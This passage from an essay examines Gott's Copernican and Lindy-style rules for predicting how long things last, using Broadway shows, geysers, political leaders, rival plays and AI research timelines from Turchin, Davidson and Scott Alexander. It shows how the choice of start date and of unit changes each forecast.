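| Company, 5 years | 50% | 71% |
| Company, 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Company, 20 years | 50% | 25% |
| Company, 50 years | 50% | 3% |

The rule is about right for a ten-year-old company and badly wrong for a 50-year-old one. But if new companies appear at a steady rate, Gott's 95% interval would be right for about 95% of all the companies trading on a random day, so the rule would pass a test like the one on Broadway.

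The theatre figures are less reliable for very long runs, because few shows lasted that long and Hill fitted the line by eye. *The Mousetrap* had reached 7,519 performances by the end of 1970 and was still running. If the risk of closing is a constant 1 in 850 per performance, a show that has reached 1,000 performances has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching 7,519. Gott's rule puts the chance at 13%, so it may describe the rare very long runs better than Hill's line does.

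Political leaders may suit the rule better than companies do. Gott quotes a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already spent in power predicted a leader's remaining time better than anything else they examined. We would expect this if the hazard rate changes strongly with time in office, but Gott's rule requires the rate to halve each time the tenure doubles. Gott published only the total score for his 313 leaders. Testing the rule itself would require grouping them by how long they had held office in May 1993 and counting how many in each group stayed as long again.

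## How the choice of what to time changes the forecast, for AI and in general

Anyone who applies the rule to a single thing has to assume they are observing it at a random moment, as in Gott's tests. They also have to decide what the thing is, when it began and what unit to measure its age in. The rule doesn't specify any of this, and for AI these choices change the forecast by decades.

Gott gives a wedding as an example of a moment that isn't random, because the guests came to see the marriage begin. He also makes an exception for the age of the Universe, because no intelligent observers existed until long after the Big Bang.

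Monton and Kierland ask why the wedding is an exception, and conclude that seeing something at a special moment isn't enough to rule out using the rule. They imagine a park full of geysers, where a ranger takes you to see a geyser at the one point in its eruption when it shoots purple liquid. You have no idea whether the purple phase comes early or late, so they think you can still use the rule. But if a tour bus takes you to watch a geyser start erupting, you would see the eruption when it was a few minutes old however long it was going to last, so you can't use its age to predict how long it will last. This is a selection effect, meaning that the way you came to look determined what you would see.

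Suppose you know that either all geysers erupt for an hour or all erupt for years, and the bus happens to pass one that started a few minutes ago. Monton and Kierland take the eruption's young age as evidence that eruptions last an hour. They are right only if the bus was sure to pass an active geyser, which is Bostrom's condition that you could not have looked before the eruption began or after it ended. If the bus would also have driven past quiet geysers, and eruptions start equally often on both hypotheses, length bias cancels this evidence, as it did for Caves's theatre shows.

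### Does the random moment need evidence?

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, argues that random sampling is an empirical claim and that Gott's tests of it are too weak. He compares testing it with the 95% interval to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. The assumption also makes more specific predictions. Of repressive regimes about 50 years old, as the Soviet Union was in 1969, one in forty should fall within 1.3 years and one in forty should last more than another 1,950 years. Of barriers like the Berlin Wall that have stood for eight years, one in forty should stand for more than another 312. Sober doubts these predictions, although he has no counts of regimes or barriers.

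Sober does have data on extinction. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen assembled evidence that, within a taxonomic group, the chance that a genus or family dies out does not depend on how long it has existed. Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that living things adapt just fast enough to keep up with a changing environment, so they get no safer with time. Gott's rule implies that older genera and families should last longer. Sober concedes that genera and families are not species, but he thinks the evidence shows that nobody can work out the pattern of extinction without observing it.

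This is a good objection to the rule's odds, but it doesn't show that 1969 was a special year for the Soviet Union. Monton and Kierland say that Sober really wants evidence for Gott's prior.

They answer Sober with two more geysers. Suppose you know nothing about how long geysers erupt, and you find one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another that has been erupting for years. You would think little of it if the first stopped while you watched, but you would be amazed to have arrived just as the second stopped. Sober makes no predictions without data, so he should find both equally unsurprising. They imagine him replying that, for all you know, nearly all geysers last for millions of years and most of those in this park are about to stop. They grant that this is possible and that his agnosticism is not irrational, but they think it more likely that you are in one of the many situations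 where it would be surprising if the old geyser stopped.

Most people would probably share their reaction, but it supports only Monton and Kierland's weaker thesis, that the older geyser is likely to last longer. It doesn't support the rule's claim that each geyser has an even chance of lasting as long again.

### Two plays and one clock

Each geyser has its own clock. The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, found a contradiction when one clock times two things together. Play A has run for $x$ weeks and play B for $y$ weeks, and A is the older. "Both plays are running" has been true for only $y$ weeks, since B opened. The rule therefore gives these chances for $z$ weeks from now:

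$$P(A) = \frac{x}{x+z} \qquad P(B) = \frac{y}{y+z} \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) = \frac{y}{y+z}$$

The chance that A is still running, given that B is, equals the chance that both are running divided by the chance that B is, which is 1. So A, the older play, is certain not to close before B. If A is 100 weeks old and B is 10, the rule gives A a 91% chance of lasting ten more weeks, but this rises to 100% once you learn that B will last that long.

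Commenters under the post proposed several restrictions on the rule. One argued that the moment of observation is not random for A, because nobody could have seen both plays running before B opened. Another answered that a theatregoer who has heard only of A can surely use the rule, and that somebody else watching B doesn't change this. The same commenter suggested applying the rule to each play but not to the combination. Weatherson replied that every event is logically related to some combination, so banning the rule in such cases would leave nothing to predict with it.

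The restriction to single plays does work if you start from priors. Give each play its own Jeffreys prior, treat the plays as independent, and multiply:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = \frac{x}{x+z} \times \frac{y}{y+z}$$

In the example this is 45%, and learning that B will last leaves A's chance at 91%. The contradiction disappears because the combination no longer gets its own Jeffreys prior. But you must then decide which things do get one. Suppose a show will close as soon as it loses either its star or its theatre, and it has had both since it opened. Timing the show gives it a 50% chance of doubling its run, while timing the star and the theatre separately gives it 25%. To choose between these forecasts, you need to know something about how shows close.

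Weatherson also offered to bet against the rule on the iPhone, which was then three weeks old. The rule gave it even odds of being gone within another three weeks, and about a 0.3% chance of still being on sale more than 19 years later, as it is. Gott could fairly compare this to the wedding example, since people were discussing the iPhone because it had just come out. That defence is harder to use for Weatherson's other example, Australia's population, which had been above four million for about a century. The rule gave it a 9% chance of falling below that within ten years.

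### Years or papers

A moment that is random when measured in one unit, such as years, may not be random in another. Counting births instead of years makes the forecast end of humanity more than 200 times sooner. Forecasts of AI research involve a similar choice of unit.

In 2015 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, applied the rule to the creation of "strong AI". Its author appears to be Alexey Turchin, who later repeated the method and cited his own 2015 discussion of it. The post dates the start of AI research to 1950, which made the field 65 years old. From that age, the rule gave a 50% chance of strong AI by 2080 and a 95% chance within about 1,300 years.

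The post then counts publications. If the total doubles every five years, researchers will publish as much in the next five years as in the whole history of the field, so the date for a 50% chance moves from 2080 to 2020. A 95% chance requires the total to grow twentyfold, which takes a little over four doublings, and the post puts this at 2035.

The figures quoted in the post show growth of at least 100% every five years from 1965 to 1995, but only about 50% every five years from 1995 to 2010. The author chose the faster rate, a doubling every five years, because of the recent boom in neural networks. The last row below uses the slower rate.

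| What to count, starting in 1950 | Even odds by | 95% by |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2080 | about 3250 |
| Publications, doubling every five years | 2020 | about 2037 |
| Publications, growing 50% every five years | about 2024 | about 2052 |

Preferring the second row to the first makes sense only if you think of yourself as observing from a random paper rather than a random year. The post's author concedes that he did no actual work on AI, and that the moment was not really random, since he could not have applied the method before hearing of it.

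More basically, one commenter pointed out that the rule predicts only when the thing you time will end, and growth in AI research could end without success. Growth could stop because researchers had built a strongly superhuman AI, but also because they had found AI to be impossible, moved on to something more exciting or run out of resources. The 95% forecast for 2035 should therefore mean only that exponential growth will have stopped by then. Likewise, the forecast for 2080 is about when the period of research that began in 1950 will end, whether or not that research succeeds.

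Strong AI had not arrived by the end of 2020, which is only weak evidence against a forecast made at even odds. By late 2026 AI models had settled famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although people still did some professional work better. Applying the rule to the field's age in years today gives even odds by 2102, 22 years later than the date in the post. Each further year of research makes that date two years later, however much progress researchers make.

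Turchin repeated the calculation in 2018 in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*. Starting from 1951, he got even odds by 2085. He then supposed that a recent tenfold rise in the number of researchers made the crucial idea ten times as likely to appear in any given year, which cut the wait from 67 years to about seven and moved the date to 2025. He called this "just speculation".

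The choice of unit can also make AI look remote. Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, argues against expecting a singularity, a sudden transformation by technology, in our own lifetimes. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, he compares a 100-year life with 300,000 years of human existence, or one part in 3,000. Our time is much less unusual when counted in people, because about 7% of everyone ever born is alive now. Gwern (2025), in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, parodied the whole practice by counting mentions of the doomsday argument on LessWrong. He found 44 in 16 years, predicted 44 more by 2041, and concluded that AI was a long way off and everyone could relax.

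### Adding a first guess

In 2021 Tom Davidson tried a more careful version in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to estimate the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Like the LessWrong post, the report starts from the age of the field, which Davidson dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth.

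He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is $1/(n+2)$. By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of success is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. Gott's rule also gives $16/(64+16)$, or 20%, for those 16 years.

Davidson rejects this result because of what the same method would have implied in 1956. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly ones. He therefore adds an initial estimate, $1/N$, of the chance of success in the first trial. After $n$ failures the chance for the next one becomes

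$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

where $v$ controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson's central values are $N = 300$ and $v = 1$. He chose 300 partly by looking at other technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, though he calls all his arguments for it fairly weak. The yearly chance then falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364 over the 64 years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Gott's rule would give the same 4% for a field 363 years old, so the first guess works like 299 extra years of failure.

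Those extra years also make the start date matter less. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%. With a first guess of 1 in 300, the same move raises it only from 3% to 5%. The unit still matters, since Davidson gets 4% when he counts calendar years, 8% when he counts the work of researchers and 15% when he counts the computing power used to develop AI. He gets about 8% when he combines these and allows some chance that AGI is impossible, though plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%.

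Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come to AGI, and noted that some people would consider it the most important evidence. His 8% was a starting point for someone who knew only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet succeeded, and anyone following AI in 2026 knows more than that.

### Lindy's law and the AI trend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used Lindy's law to forecast the pace of AI progress. He was answering people who say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out. He agreed, but said we can't use this to predict when the curve will flatten. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off sooner than they did, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

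Alexander thinks forecasters who understand what drives a trend should model it explicitly, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak. Forecasters who model AI this way think developers can keep scaling it at the current rate for another few years. Lindy's law is his default for people who distrust such models and regard AI as a complete mystery. Most people date the era of scaling from 2019, so the trend was seven years old, and under the law he expects it to last another seven on average. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%, which is $2/(7+2)$.

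That 22% comes from taking seven years as the median remaining lifetime, as in Gott's rule. If seven years is the average, as in Mandelbrot's version of Lindy's law, the chance of an end within two years is 40%.

The start date matters even more. Alexander says that AI had been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and also that the trend's age should be measured from the last time it changed shape. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists landmarks in the development of modern language models, several of which could count as such a change.

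| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, the design behind language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
| Models that reason step by step, late 2024 | 18 months | 57% |

Someone who regards AI as a complete mystery has no way to choose a row. Deciding whether step-by-step reasoning continued the old trend or began a new one takes the kind of knowledge the law is meant to do without. Events since May cannot settle the question either. With a 2019 start, the trend had only about an 8% chance of ending by December 2026, so it was likely to survive.

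The best objection to the essay is that Lindy's law holds only for things whose lifetimes follow a power law, and nobody has shown that the lifetimes of exponential trends do. Alexander partly concedes this when he says he doesn't know what such a distribution would mean for AI. There is also reason to doubt that exponential trends fit, because exponential growth uses up whatever feeds it, while a book can stay in print without using up its readers. Suppose an epidemic starts from one case in a city of a million and doubles every three days. After 48 days it has infected about 65,000 people. At that rate it will run out of people to infect in less than 12 more days, but Gott's rule gives the doubling an 80% chance of lasting at least another 12.

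AI has trends of this kind too. Turchin cites a 2018 finding by OpenAI that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Under Lindy's law, that growth had an even chance of continuing for as long again, which at the same rate would have taken computing power to 90 billion times its 2012 level. A forecaster in 2018 could have checked that forecast against the price of chips and the money available to buy them.
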